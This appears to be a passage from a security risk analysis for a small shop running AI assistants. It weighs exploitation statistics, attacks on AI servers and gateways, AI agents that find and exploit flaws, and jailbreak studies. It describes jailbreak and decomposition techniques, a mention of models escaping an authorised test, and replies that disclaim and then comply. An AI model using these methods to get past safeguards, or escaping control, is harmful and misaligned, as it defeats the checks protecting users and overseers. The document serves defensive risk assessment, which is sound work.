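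*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) found that 96.1% of exploited flaws required no authentication, compared with 95.5% of all flaws. The first figure is misleading on its own because it is barely higher than the second. The study used version 2 of CVSS, which defined authentication differently, so its percentages aren't comparable with later ones.

| Exploited flaws | No-login share among exploited | No-login share among all | Ratio |
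|---|---|---|---|
| Allodi and Massacci, 2013 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 1.2 |
| Jacobs and colleagues, December 2022 | 88.1% | 70% | 3.2 |
| Recorded Future, first half of 2026 | 68% | 64–70% (Rapid7; Jacobs and colleagues) | 0.9–1.2 |
| Rapid7, third quarter of 2026 (also remote, with no victim action) | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |

The shares used for comparison with Recorded Future's flaws come from other sources and periods. That may not matter much, because Gueye and Mell (2021), in *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape*, found that the mix of published flaws barely changed between 2015 and 2019. But AI tools now find many more flaws than people used to, and they may not find the same kinds. A current figure will also be harder to get because NIST no longer adds its own analysis to every flaw it receives, according to Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026).

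Even if the ratio of three were reliable, it could overstate how much a login lowers the likelihood that a particular flaw is exploited, because flaws behind logins are often in different software from flaws in the open. If many of the flaws behind logins are in obscure business tools, they would attract few attacks even without a login. Three is still a reasonable starting point for an ordinary software flaw, though the evidence is consistent with anything from one to five.

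### What EPSS adds

The lack of a login requirement is a weak predictor of whether attackers will use a flaw. In December 2022, about 4% of all published flaws came under attack, compared with 5.1% of those that needed no login. A company that fixed every flaw that needed no login would have fixed more than 130,000, most of which were not attacked.

EPSS is meant to do better by combining many clues. Jacobs and colleagues describe version 3, since replaced, which used 1,477 facts about each flaw, such as its age, its vendor, its CVSS ratings, words in its description and whether anyone had published code that exploits it. Four organisations supplied daily records of which flaws their sensors detected attackers trying to exploit. The researchers used a year of this data to train a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. They then tested the result on attacks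 from a later month not included in the training data.

The most influential fact was the number of references in a flaw's catalogue entry, a rough measure of how much attention the flaw has had. The phrases "remote attackers" and "code execution" in the description came next, followed by exploit code published in Exploit-DB, a public collection. When the researchers grouped related facts, published exploit code mattered most. The login requirement isn't among the top four, though "remote attackers" probably captures some of the same information.

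In the test, EPSS did far better than CVSS. At the cut-off that best balanced false alarms against missed attacks, EPSS flagged 3.5% of all flaws. Attackers went after 78.5% of the flagged flaws, and these made up 67.8% of all flaws under attack. At its own best cut-off, CVSS flagged 13.7% of flaws, and attackers went after only 6.5% of those.

The part of CVSS meant to measure ease of exploitation is especially uninformative about which flaws attackers will use. Allodi and Massacci found that almost all flaws scored between 8 and 10 on it, whether or not attackers had used them.

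EPSS has done less well at predicting new attacks. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) looked up the past scores of 1,226 flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Before CISA listed them, EPSS had given only 19.9% of these flaws a forecast of 50% or more, and 22.4% had no score. The researchers also examined 600 Microsoft flaws, 13 of which were on CISA's list. CVSS rated 12 of the 13 above 7, while EPSS gave nine of them less than 10%. But CVSS gave high ratings to more than half of the 600 flaws, so a high rating did little to distinguish the exploited ones.

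These findings are easier to reconcile than they look, partly because Jacobs and colleagues counted every flaw under attack in a given month, and attackers keep using old flaws for years. Predicting that last month's attacks will continue is much easier than predicting which unused flaw will be exploited. The most influential clues also take time to appear, since people have to write about a flaw and publish code for it. Rapid7 puts the average time from disclosure to first exploitation at three days for serious flaws exploited in the third quarter of 2026, which leaves little time for those clues to appear.

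EPSS is useful to the shop mainly for W2. If the agent-building tool on its trial server has a catalogued flaw, the shop can look up that flaw's EPSS score. But no catalogue will list the shop's own mistake of leaving the server open without a login, so a low score would not be a reason to leave the server as it is.

### Attacks that sensors miss

All of these ratios depend on which attacks are detected. Some of the sensors behind EPSS are honeypots, decoy machines that exist only to record attacks. Others compare network traffic with patterns of known attacks. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that these sensors mostly detect network attacks on public-facing machines, and only those that match an existing pattern. A honeypot is good at catching a scanner that tries every address on the internet, but it has no real customers whose passwords an attacker could steal and quietly use there. Recorded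 Future's list may have the same bias, because some of its entries are based on honeypot sightings.

Uneven detection could explain some or all of the observed ratio of 3.2. Suppose sensors detect 80% of the no-login flaws that attackers use but only 40% of the flaws they use behind a login. The observed ratio would then be twice the true ratio, which would be 1.6. If sensors detected only 20% of the flaws used behind a login, the true ratio would be 0.8 and the apparent benefit of the login would disappear. Nobody knows the real detection rates, which is the main reason to treat the factor of three with caution.

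On the other hand, the ratios could understate how much a login helps, because they count each flaw once, whether attackers tried it on two servers or a million. The shop wants to know whether anyone will attack its own server. Attackers can scan the whole internet for a flaw that needs no login, but they may use a flaw behind a login against only a few chosen victims. For a small shop that nobody has singled out, a login could therefore lower the likelihood by much more than a factor of three.

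Attacks on a single chosen victim are particularly hard to find in the data. Allodi and Massacci warned that such attacks seldom appear in the antivirus company records they used. Hellsten and colleagues compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers disrupted in 2015. They note that flaws in substation equipment get very low EPSS scores, and attribute this to the difficulty of making money from attacking it. That is probably part of the reason, but few sensors monitor such equipment either, so a low score does not show that attackers leave it alone.

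Incident responders start from the damage and work back to how the attacker got in, so they find stolen accounts that a honeypot never would. This helps explain why Rapid7 found valid accounts behind 43.9% of its 2025 cases, while the sensor data point so strongly to flaws that need no login. But responders investigate only what a victim has noticed, so they may never see a thief who reads a few customer records and leaves.

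### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are rarely catalogued, so the shop can't look up scores or forecasts for them. The factor of three doesn't transfer to them either, because it comes from software flaws, many of which can be exploited on every try, whereas a jailbreak may need many tries.

The comparison with a base rate does apply here, and the shop can make it using its own logs. Suppose people who haven't logged in send 90% of the abusive messages to an assistant and 95% of all messages. The odds ratio is (0.9 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.95 ÷ 0.05), or about 0.5, so a message from a logged-in customer is about twice as likely to be abusive. The 90% figure alone is therefore a weak argument for requiring a login. Perhaps the most persistent attackers have registered to get a higher message limit.

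The logs also have a detection bias. A filter for abusive language will catch many attempts on the public assistant (W1), because both the request and the reply tend to contain rude words, but it will miss a customer who politely asks the order agent about someone else's order (W4). If the shop compared the two by counting alerts, it would wrongly conclude that the login on W4 had stopped nearly all attacks. To find the attacks on W4, it would have to check whether each order the agent looked up belonged to the customer who asked.

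The shop could learn more from a trial than from its existing logs. It could require a login from a random half of its visitors for two weeks and compare the number of attempts in each half. The comparison would probably exaggerate the login's benefit, because an attacker who meets the login page may clear their cookies and return until they get the open version. Requiring a login from everyone in alternate weeks would make that harder, though a patient attacker could still wait for an open week.

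A login probably doesn't lower the likelihood that outsiders exploit indirect prompt injection, because their emails reach the email assistant (W3) without one. Multi-factor authentication is still worth adding to the assistant's login, because without it a thief with an employee's password could open the assistant and type instructions directly.

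## What attackers do to AI software with and without a login

Requiring a login affects what attackers do as well as how many of them try. Someone who finds an open server by scanning usually knows nothing about its owner and takes what almost any open server has, such as saved keys and computing power. Someone who makes the effort to get an account usually wants what that particular account can reach. Security firms have recorded both kinds of attack on the software around AI models, in one case with timings accurate to the second.

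### What attackers want from an open server

A company that runs an AI assistant often rents the model from a provider, which charges by use. The company's server identifies itself with an API key, a long password for programs. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the company's expense, which security researchers call "LLMjacking", or sell that access to someone else. AI servers also attract attackers because some have fast processors that can mine cryptocurrency, and many connect to their owners' other systems.

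Garrity counts 28 flaws in AI products among the 495 that VulnCheck added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. They affected tools for building models, running agents and passing requests to model providers, among others. VulnCheck also runs decoys, which are real servers with real flaws. On these it saw attackers use 10 of the 28 AI flaws (36%) and 51 of the other 467 (11%). This could be because AI products attract more indiscriminate scanning than other software, or because VulnCheck, which chooses the products it runs as decoys, set up more AI servers.

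eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* describes attacks on decoy AI servers run by the security firm Wiz. Attackers exploited a program called LiteLLM, mined cryptocurrency, and tried to extract credentials from running AI systems. They also sent "blind" prompt injections, whose results they could not see. An attacker can do all of this without knowing who owns the server.

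### PraisonAI and Langflow

PraisonAI, a free toolkit for running several AI agents together, included an older server program whose login was switched off in the code. Anyone who could reach the server could list the operator's agents and start them. GitHub published a warning about this at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026. *CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026) describes what happened next on servers that the security firm Sysdig runs to detect attacks.

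At 17:32, a machine at a rented internet address made about 70 requests in 50 seconds, checking for common mistakes such as password files left in public view. Eight minutes later it made about 70 more, this time checking for AI agent software. At 17:40:55, less than four hours after the warning, it requested PraisonAI's list of agents without logging in, but it never tried to start them. The scanner's requests openly identified it as "CVE-Detector/1.0".

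Clark calls this exploitation and thinks the scanner was compiling a list of vulnerable servers for other tools to attack later. That is plausible, but Sysdig recorded only the search. The four-hour figure therefore measures how quickly attackers start looking for vulnerable servers, and the first harmful use may have come much later or not at all.

An attacker who started the agents could not have given them orders, because the server ignored the caller's message and ran whatever task the operator had set up. The simplest abuse would have been to run that task repeatedly at the operator's expense. If the task involved sending messages or changing files, the attacker could have triggered those actions too. PraisonAI's maintainers, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), likewise said that the impact depended on what the operator had allowed the agents to do. A severity score in a public catalogue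 can't reflect this, so operators have to assess the impact themselves.

Attackers evidently don't restrict themselves to famous products, since PraisonAI had only about 7,100 stars on GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like. Keeping the software up to date would not have helped, because even the latest version was vulnerable when the warning came out. An operator could have avoided the problem only by noticing that the server had no login. The operator could not have spotted an attack in the server's logs, because a stranger's request looked the same as a legitimate one.

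Attackers went further with Langflow, the tool for building AI applications. *Langflow flaw* (Sandle, 2026) describes a defect in its file upload, reported in June 2026, that let an attacker write files anywhere on the system. The Langflow break-ins that Garrity describes, which involved stolen credentials and mining software, took place on VulnCheck's decoys. The attackers used two flaws to get in. Garrity doesn't mention whether they needed a login, but a decoy has no employees whose passwords a thief could buy, so they probably either didn't need one or found a way around it.

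The owner of a real server would most likely notice the mining first, because it slows the machine down. A copied API key keeps working for its owner, who may learn of the theft only from the provider's bill. An owner who removes the mining software and stops there therefore still has the more expensive problem, the stolen key. Neither flaw was on CISA's list when Garrity wrote, so a company that relied on that list alone would have had no warning.

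The shop's trial server (W2) is the same kind of target, so the shop can expect attackers to treat it the same way, even though it holds no customer data.

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that companies put between their own software and the models they pay for. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*, it works with more than 100 model providers and can store a key for each. Someone who takes over one gateway may therefore be able to use models from several providers and read every prompt and reply that passes through. The same article says Wiz found LiteLLM in roughly a third of the cloud environments in its data.

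A LiteLLM gateway's "master key" gives administrator rights over the gateway. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that Wiz found 3,074 gateways open to the internet in February 2026, and that 294 of them accepted the example key printed in LiteLLM's setup guide. On 103 of these, the operator had kept the example key, while the other 191 had no key set and would have accepted anything.

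Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000 gateways, but most of them appeared to be decoys or test systems. Nobody can tell from the two scans whether the number of real open gateways rose or fell. The same problem affects any recent count of exposed AI servers, because researchers put vulnerable servers online to study attackers.

LiteLLM's maintainers consider a missing master key the operator's mistake, and their security policy does not count it as a vulnerability. That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it means a gateway anyone can take over may have no catalogued flaw, and so no CVSS score or EPSS forecast.

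Wiz and the maintainers also disagreed about a flaw that lets an administrator run code on the gateway. Wiz demonstrated that this gives full control of the container, the sealed-off environment in which the gateway runs. The maintainers gave the flaw a CVSS score of 2.1 out of 10 because an attacker needs a highly privileged account. That reasoning holds if the master key is secret, but on the 294 gateways that accepted the example key, anyone who had read the setup guide had that level of access. A low CVSS score based on the access an attacker needs is reliable only if that access is hard to get, so testers should check this before relying on the score.

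There are several ways into LiteLLM, and the evidence that attackers use them varies:

| Way in | What the attacker needs | What is known about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or example master key | Nothing | Wiz counted 294 open gateways, which shows exposure and not attacks |
| Faulty login check | Nothing, because the gateway accepts a worthless token | Wiz reported the flaw and studied attacks on LiteLLM decoys |
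| Running code as an administrator | The master key | Wiz demonstrated it |
| Malicious copies of LiteLLM | Stolen access to a developer's account | Attackers published them in October 2026 |

CISA confirmed in September 2026 that attackers were exploiting LiteLLM outside decoy studies. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists LiteLLM among the software affected by seven flaws added to the agency's catalogue, along with Kestra and Starlette, two other developer tools. The listing doesn't identify the victims or describe their losses. Torres (2026), in *3 flaws exploited*, reports that VulnCheck has also listed three other LiteLLM flaws as exploited, none of which was on CISA's list.

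*LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in the October attack, hackers stole tokens that let a program act as a GitHub user. They used the tokens to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI and Docker, two services from which companies download software. They also used the tokens to approve these versions, so a rule that someone must approve each release did not stop them. The attack did not require an exposed gateway, so a company that had put its gateway behind a strong login could still have installed a malicious version as a routine update.

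### Attacks that need an account

Stealing an account takes more work than finding an open server, but it can be more valuable to the attacker. In a lawsuit that began in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of running a business on stolen access. According to Microsoft, the group used customer credentials it had collected from public sources. Some members built tools for using other people's accounts on AI services and getting around the safety filters, and others adapted and resold the tools. Buyers then used them to make prohibited images, including sexual images of celebrities.

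The victims were paying customers who had left their keys where others could find them. Microsoft's login worked as intended and let in anyone with a valid key. Stolen access and jailbreaks can go together, as they did here, because people who want a model to break its rules risk losing their own accounts and so have a reason to use someone else's.

*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) cites an Amazon investigation of more recent thefts, in which groups used AI agents to search for keys to AI models. The groups used the stolen keys to pay for the models that ran the agents, which then found more keys. Continuing such an operation costs the groups little, so they can afford to go after low-value keys.

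A stolen credential can also lead quickly to control of a whole cloud account. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) describes an attacker who took credentials that the victim had stored carelessly on Amazon's cloud service, identified the administrators' accounts and ran code on the victim's systems, all within eight minutes. At that speed, an employee who waits even a few minutes to respond to an alert may be too late. Sysdig's investigators concluded that the attacker had used language models throughout, partly because the attacker's work contained hallucinations, the invented details that such models produce.

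Some attackers open their own accounts. Google reports frequent attempts at model extraction, in which someone sends a model many questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Google attributes these attempts to private companies, which have a motive because a copy costs far less than the original. Each question looks like ordinary use, so only the number and pattern of questions reveal the attempt.

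 Each question looks like ordinary use, so only the number and pattern of the questions give the attempt away.

A customer who goes after other customers' data is in a similar position. Suppose a thief wants one order from each of the shop's 8,000 customers, and the order agent (W4) reveals another person's order half the time. The thief needs about 16,000 tries. With a limit of 20 messages a day per account, that would take 800 accounts for one day ($208 at $0.26 each) or one account for more than two years. The shop could notice a burst of 800 new accounts that each ask about 20 orders, but it would have much more trouble noticing a customer who looks up a neighbour's order once.

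Insiders already have a login, so they do not need to steal one or register. An administrator who changes the assistants' instructions (W5) uses the settings page as intended, and the logs show an authorised change. Employers can deal with dishonest employees privately, so the shortage of public cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

Attackers probably make far fewer attempts through accounts than against open servers, because each account takes some work to get and provides only one way in. The attempts are also more selective, since there is little point in stealing a login without some idea of what it can reach. But a few attempts can still lead to many break-ins, as Rapid7's finding about valid accounts showed. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), whose title uses the US government's current term for AI, warns that attackers are taking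 over accounts and tokens that belong to programs. Their activity then blends in with normal business. For example, if a program reads customer records all day, a thief using its account can read a few more without attracting much attention.

Attacks that need no login can also supply the credentials for attacks that do. A key that a scanner takes from one company's open server works as a valid login at a model provider or cloud service, where the attacker looks like a paying customer. Taking the trial server off the internet would therefore also protect the shop's accounts with those services. After a break-in, the shop would have to replace every key stored on the server, because copied keys would still work after the server was closed.

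### Whether AI tools replace skill

Until recently, low-skill attackers could exploit only flaws for which someone else had published instructions or tools. AI agents may change that. ARTEX and Cairn are free programs for penetration testing, in which companies pay hackers to test their defences. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the program directs AI agents that plan and carry out the attack. According to Greig, the FBI warned in November 2026 that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once, and that some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours.

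ARTEX appeared in August 2026. Its developer later removed it from GitHub, but copies remain in circulation, and the security firm Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. That figure is a minimum because other installations are behind firewalls. Legitimate testers also use the program, so the figure is not a count of criminals.

Some known users of ARTEX are experienced attackers. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including Salt Typhoon, which has links to the Chinese state, and finds that they use ARTEX to "accelerate their existing workflows". Groups like these could break into networks before ARTEX existed. However, Microsoft gives names to groups it has tracked for some time, so its list tends to leave out beginners.

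The best evidence of what agents can do without much help comes from a Cairn server that an attacker left without a password. Amazon found it on 10 September 2026, with a full history of the operator's prompts and the agents' work. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, describes the campaign, which had started two days earlier. The operator, whom Amazon links to China with moderate confidence, gave the agents a list of university servers in East Asia and told them to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands.

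The agents failed at first, spending about 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's database. On another server, they worked out about 80 usernames and tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, but none worked. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that this took over six hours.

The third target was running MONAI Label, a free program that researchers use to label medical images. The agents found that one field in its upload feature let them write files outside the intended folder. They were writing files to the server about 11 minutes after they began exploring the program, and they went on to take full control of the server. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that the program's maintainers didn't know about it and had no fix. It therefore had no EPSS forecast, and the agents had no published instructions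 to copy.

Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical Imaging Software* that MONAI Label has no login by default and that exploiting the flaw requires no account. In the same two days, the same agents succeeded against this program but failed to guess their way past a login on another server. This is only one campaign, and the servers differed in other ways too, but it suggests that even a plain password prompt can help against this kind of attacker. The agents tried about 375 passwords per username, so a server that locked each account after ten failures would have stopped the guessing after 800 tries in total.

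Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* (2026) notes that the operator directed the agents into a second university's network, where Amazon infers that they used the same flaw. The operator still chose the targets and decided what to do next, but the agents found the flaw and wrote the attack, which used to be the difficult part.

Seven months earlier, in February, Amazon had reported on hackers who used AI with less success. Once inside a network, they "largely failed" at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks, and they moved on to other targets when they met stronger defences (Carrier Management, 2026). The two campaigns involved different tools and targets, so comparing them doesn't measure progress precisely, but anyone who still relies on the February findings is probably underestimating attackers.

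Garrity examined 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help and confirmed that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. The rate for all flaws in the same half-year was similar, at 1.4%, and Garrity concludes that flaws found with AI's help are not inherently more likely to be exploited.

The comparison is less reassuring than it looks. The 1.3% is based on only 14 cases, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. It is also the share of one particular group of flaws that attackers exploited, while the 1.4% is the number of newly exploited flaws of any age divided by the number of newly published ones. A closer match is the share of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication, which was roughly 200 flaws, or about 0.6% of those published in the half-year. That is lower than 1.3%, although some of the AI-found flaws may have had longer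 than 31 days to attract attackers.

More importantly, the 1,061 flaws came from Anthropic and a Berkeley research project, which reported them so vendors could fix them. An attacker whose agents find a flaw has no reason to report it. The MONAI Label flaw would never have entered such a dataset, so the shop can learn very little from the 1.3% about how often attackers find flaws with AI.

Recorded Future judges that in the first half of 2026 AI mostly sped up attackers' known methods rather than replacing them. In the malware it examined, AI usually helped with a single task, such as reading what was on a phone's screen, and did not run the attack. It also argues that attackers use so few of the flaws that exist because they still have to find each one, confirm it and turn it into a reliable exploit.

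That judgement was well supported for the period it covers, which ended before ARTEX appeared and the universities were attacked. Recorded Future itself mentions an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents did all of those steps with little human help. Cisco Talos, a security research group, adds that the models escaped during an authorised test in which their safeguards had been deliberately relaxed. By September, the attacker in East Asia had obtained similar results with a free program.

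AI also helps attackers against systems that require a login. CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* reports that Google discovered an AI-built attack that a well-known criminal group planned to use on a large scale. The attack bypassed the second login check in an administration tool. corsummit (2026) adds that the attackers would still have needed valid user credentials. They evidently expected to have enough for a mass attack, which is believable because criminals sell stolen logins cheaply.

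Skill still affects the results. Cisco Talos found that attackers who used AI varied widely in sophistication, depending on what they already knew. An experienced attacker can tell when an agent is wasting time and which of its findings are worth pursuing. A beginner may just leave the agent running, but the agents at the universities worked for 16 hours without a break, and running for that long makes up for a good deal of inexperience.

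AI tools also weaken two defences that small organisations rely on. One is the effort of registering, since the FBI lists accounts created within seconds among the signs of an ARTEX attack. The other is obscurity. According to Greig, the FBI found ARTEX good at exploiting systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and old services still running. Greig also cites a September study by Gambit Security of a criminal group that used Cairn to break into online retailers. The shop should therefore assume that an attacker who finds its trial server may be able to use unpublished flaws, even if they could not have found them alone.

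## Common jailbreaks and the effect of many attempts

A break-in at the trial server takes only one competent attacker. The shop's public assistant (W1), by contrast, has thousands of visitors, and most of those who try to jailbreak it know little about AI and soon give up. The chance that at least one of them succeeds depends on where they get their prompts, how many people try and how similar their attempts are.

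### How jailbreaks spread

A few people devise jailbreaks and many more copy them. *Do Anything Now* (Shen et al., 2023) covers 15,140 prompts collected during ChatGPT's first year from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Its title comes from a popular prompt that told the model to play a character without rules. Shen and colleagues identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, and found only 28 accounts that kept refining their jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Over the year, jailbreaks moved from discussion forums to websites that collect prompts, so a newcomer no longer had to join a community to find one.

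At the time, attackers could succeed by copying jailbreak prompts from the internet. The five most effective prompts succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) found that people could often write their own jailbreaks whether or not they knew much about language models. The researchers asked 92 people with varied expertise to try, and also built a prototype that generated jailbreaks automatically.

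Copied jailbreak prompts are now much less reliable. 0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is too low because 0DIN lost access to the model partway through its tests, but this doesn't affect the drop from 130 to 91. Still, somebody with the right catalogue could have jailbroken Fable 5 on the day it came out without inventing a new jailbreak.

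### What people try

Nobody outside the AI companies can count how many users attempt jailbreaks, and public discussions are a poor guide. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots and found that users mostly reported reliability problems, such as wrong answers. Most people probably do care more about correct answers than forbidden ones, but none of the 51 forums studied was devoted to jailbreaking, and someone who has found a working jailbreak is unlikely to report it as a problem.

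There is better evidence that people who attack AI systems for gain prefer simple methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) that appeared to have fooled an AI filter. The attackers used tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo, which require some knowledge of phishing but no mathematics. Microsoft's testers found that basic techniques often worked as well as computed ones, and recommend trying the basic ones first.

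A shop that follows this advice would first test prompts its visitors could find in a few minutes of searching. Each prompt may have a tiny chance of working, but visitors will try them a great many times.

### The chance of at least one success

If each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula applied earlier to the rude verse. For example, a jailbreak that works 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

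| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The 63% appears three times because, when p is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on n × p, the average number of successes. If a developer makes a model ten times harder to jailbreak but the number of attempts also grows tenfold, that chance stays about the same. A popular assistant attracts more attempts than an obscure one, so it needs a much lower jailbreak success rate per attempt to be equally safe.

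Even excellent test results leave some risk at the shop's scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, gives a score of 99.99% for resisting users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. If the shop's assistant did equally well, the chance of at least one success in a month of 3,000 attempts would be 26%. The real figure could be lower, because OpenAI used an automated attacker that is probably more skilled than the shop's visitors, or higher if the shop's rules are less clear than those in OpenAI's test.

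### Why attempts are not independent

Suppose that 1,000 visitors use prompts copied from ten websites, with 100 visitors copying the same prompt from each site, and that every prompt works either for everybody or for nobody. If each prompt has a 0.1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, compared with 63% if all 1,000 attempts were independent.

The average number of successes is one in both cases. With independent attempts, the shop would usually see zero, one or two successes. With copied prompts, it would see none 99 times out of 100, and about 100 the other time.

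Real attempts fall between these extremes. A model's output is usually partly random, so a prompt that fails for one user may work for the next. But a prompt the developer has specifically trained the model to refuse will probably keep failing however many people try it.

The shop should therefore choose its measure according to the harm each weakness causes. For W1, the chance of at least one success matters most, because one screenshot of a rude verse can embarrass the shop as much as ten. That chance depends heavily on whether attempts are independent. For the order agent (W4), the average number of leaks is more useful, because every leaked order harms another customer. The shop can estimate that average as n × p without assuming independence.

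Developers also change the odds that a jailbreak works by patching. In June 2026 a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model until 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier, a separate program that screens conversations, blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases". If the classifier missed the other 1% at random, an attacker could expect to get through within about 100 tries. It probably misses certain wordings fairly often and the rest hardly ever, so repeating a blocked prompt would achieve little.

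An attacker can make repeated attempts closer to independent by varying the prompt, for example by changing the language, the supposed speaker or the reason for asking. The attacker can also have a language model write the variations.

### Copied prompts and adaptive attacks

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on three Claude models. The tests used 7,826 harmful requests, ranging from insults to ransomware.

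The fixed attacks, the closest equivalent to copied prompts, put each request into six ready-made disguises, such as an encoding or a role-play. In a second type of attack, another model reworded the request once to make it more persuasive, for example by claiming professional authority. In the adaptive search, an attacking model wrote several versions of a prompt, dropped the ones that did badly and rewrote the others, for up to three rounds. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of five judging models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

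| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The adaptive search had a 5.02% success rate against Fable 5, about 140 times that of the fixed disguises. This ratio overstates the search's advantage because each disguise was a single message, while a search could use up to 36. The disguises worked in 17 of 46,956 messages. At that rate, 36 independent messages would have a 1.3% chance of at least one success, so the search's success rate was still about four times as high.

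The search results also show that real attempts are far from independent. Franco lists 477 successes against Fable 5 by round, with 247 in the first. If the later rounds had been independent repeats of the first, there would have been about 720 in total. The actual total was lower even though the attacking model could learn from earlier refusals. This is probably because the requests that Fable 5 was most willing to answer succeeded in the first round, leaving the harder ones for later.

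No human expert took part in these searches. The attacking model was small enough to run on local hardware and had its refusals removed, and the toolkit that directed it is free. Unskilled visitors might therefore now try attacks beyond the jailbreaks that are already public.

Newer models are not always harder to jailbreak. Persuasion worked 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. Franco used a different attacking model for the later tests, which may explain part of the increase. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because attacks on child safety became less successful. The shop should rerun its tests when its provider updates the model, even if the provider calls the update minor.

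Testers also have to read whole replies. In a small sample of confirmed successful attacks on Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the replies opened with a refusal, an objection or a claim of educational purpose, but then supplied the harmful content. One reply described the request as emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". A script that searched the first line for "I can't help with that" would have counted it as a refusal.

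### How much effort experts need

AI companies worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many different forbidden tasks. SC World reports that Anthropic's public bug bounty for jailbreaks of Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked on particular, simpler tasks. The results include only jailbreaks that people reported, though, and someone with a universal jailbreak might prefer to keep or sell it.

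Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a more controlled test. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make the model reproduce attacks on known software flaws. The firm found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

The testers got furthest by splitting an attack into requests that looked harmless, such as writing a small utility or explaining a type of flaw, and hiding the target and overall aim from Fable 5.1. Four sessions produced a working attack, but in each one a second, less capable model had to supply the critical steps. Anthropic's policy permits most of the individual requests, so blocking them would also affect programmers doing ordinary work.

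These results seem to conflict with the hundreds of harmful replies that Franco's tool extracted from the same family of models, largely because the requests covered different subjects. Anthropic's strongest safeguards on the Fable models cover cybersecurity and biology. When Franco combined the persuasion and search results, attacks using cybersecurity requests succeeded only 0.28% of the time against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. Against Fable 5.1, requests for insulting or harassing speech succeeded 27.4% of the time, and requests for psychological manipulation 45.6%.

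A shop's visitors could still succeed despite the 74 hours, because the rude verse in W1 is much closer to insulting speech than to a cyberattack, and no developer's classifier enforces a rule against making fun of the shop.

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports large improvements. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If these tests resemble the fixed set in Astra's system card, Sol was at a disadvantage, because attacking models wrote the prompts in that set specifically to beat earlier GPT models. Half of the set came from an attacker OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so that half is a fairer test of whether the improvement extends to unfamiliar jailbreaks.

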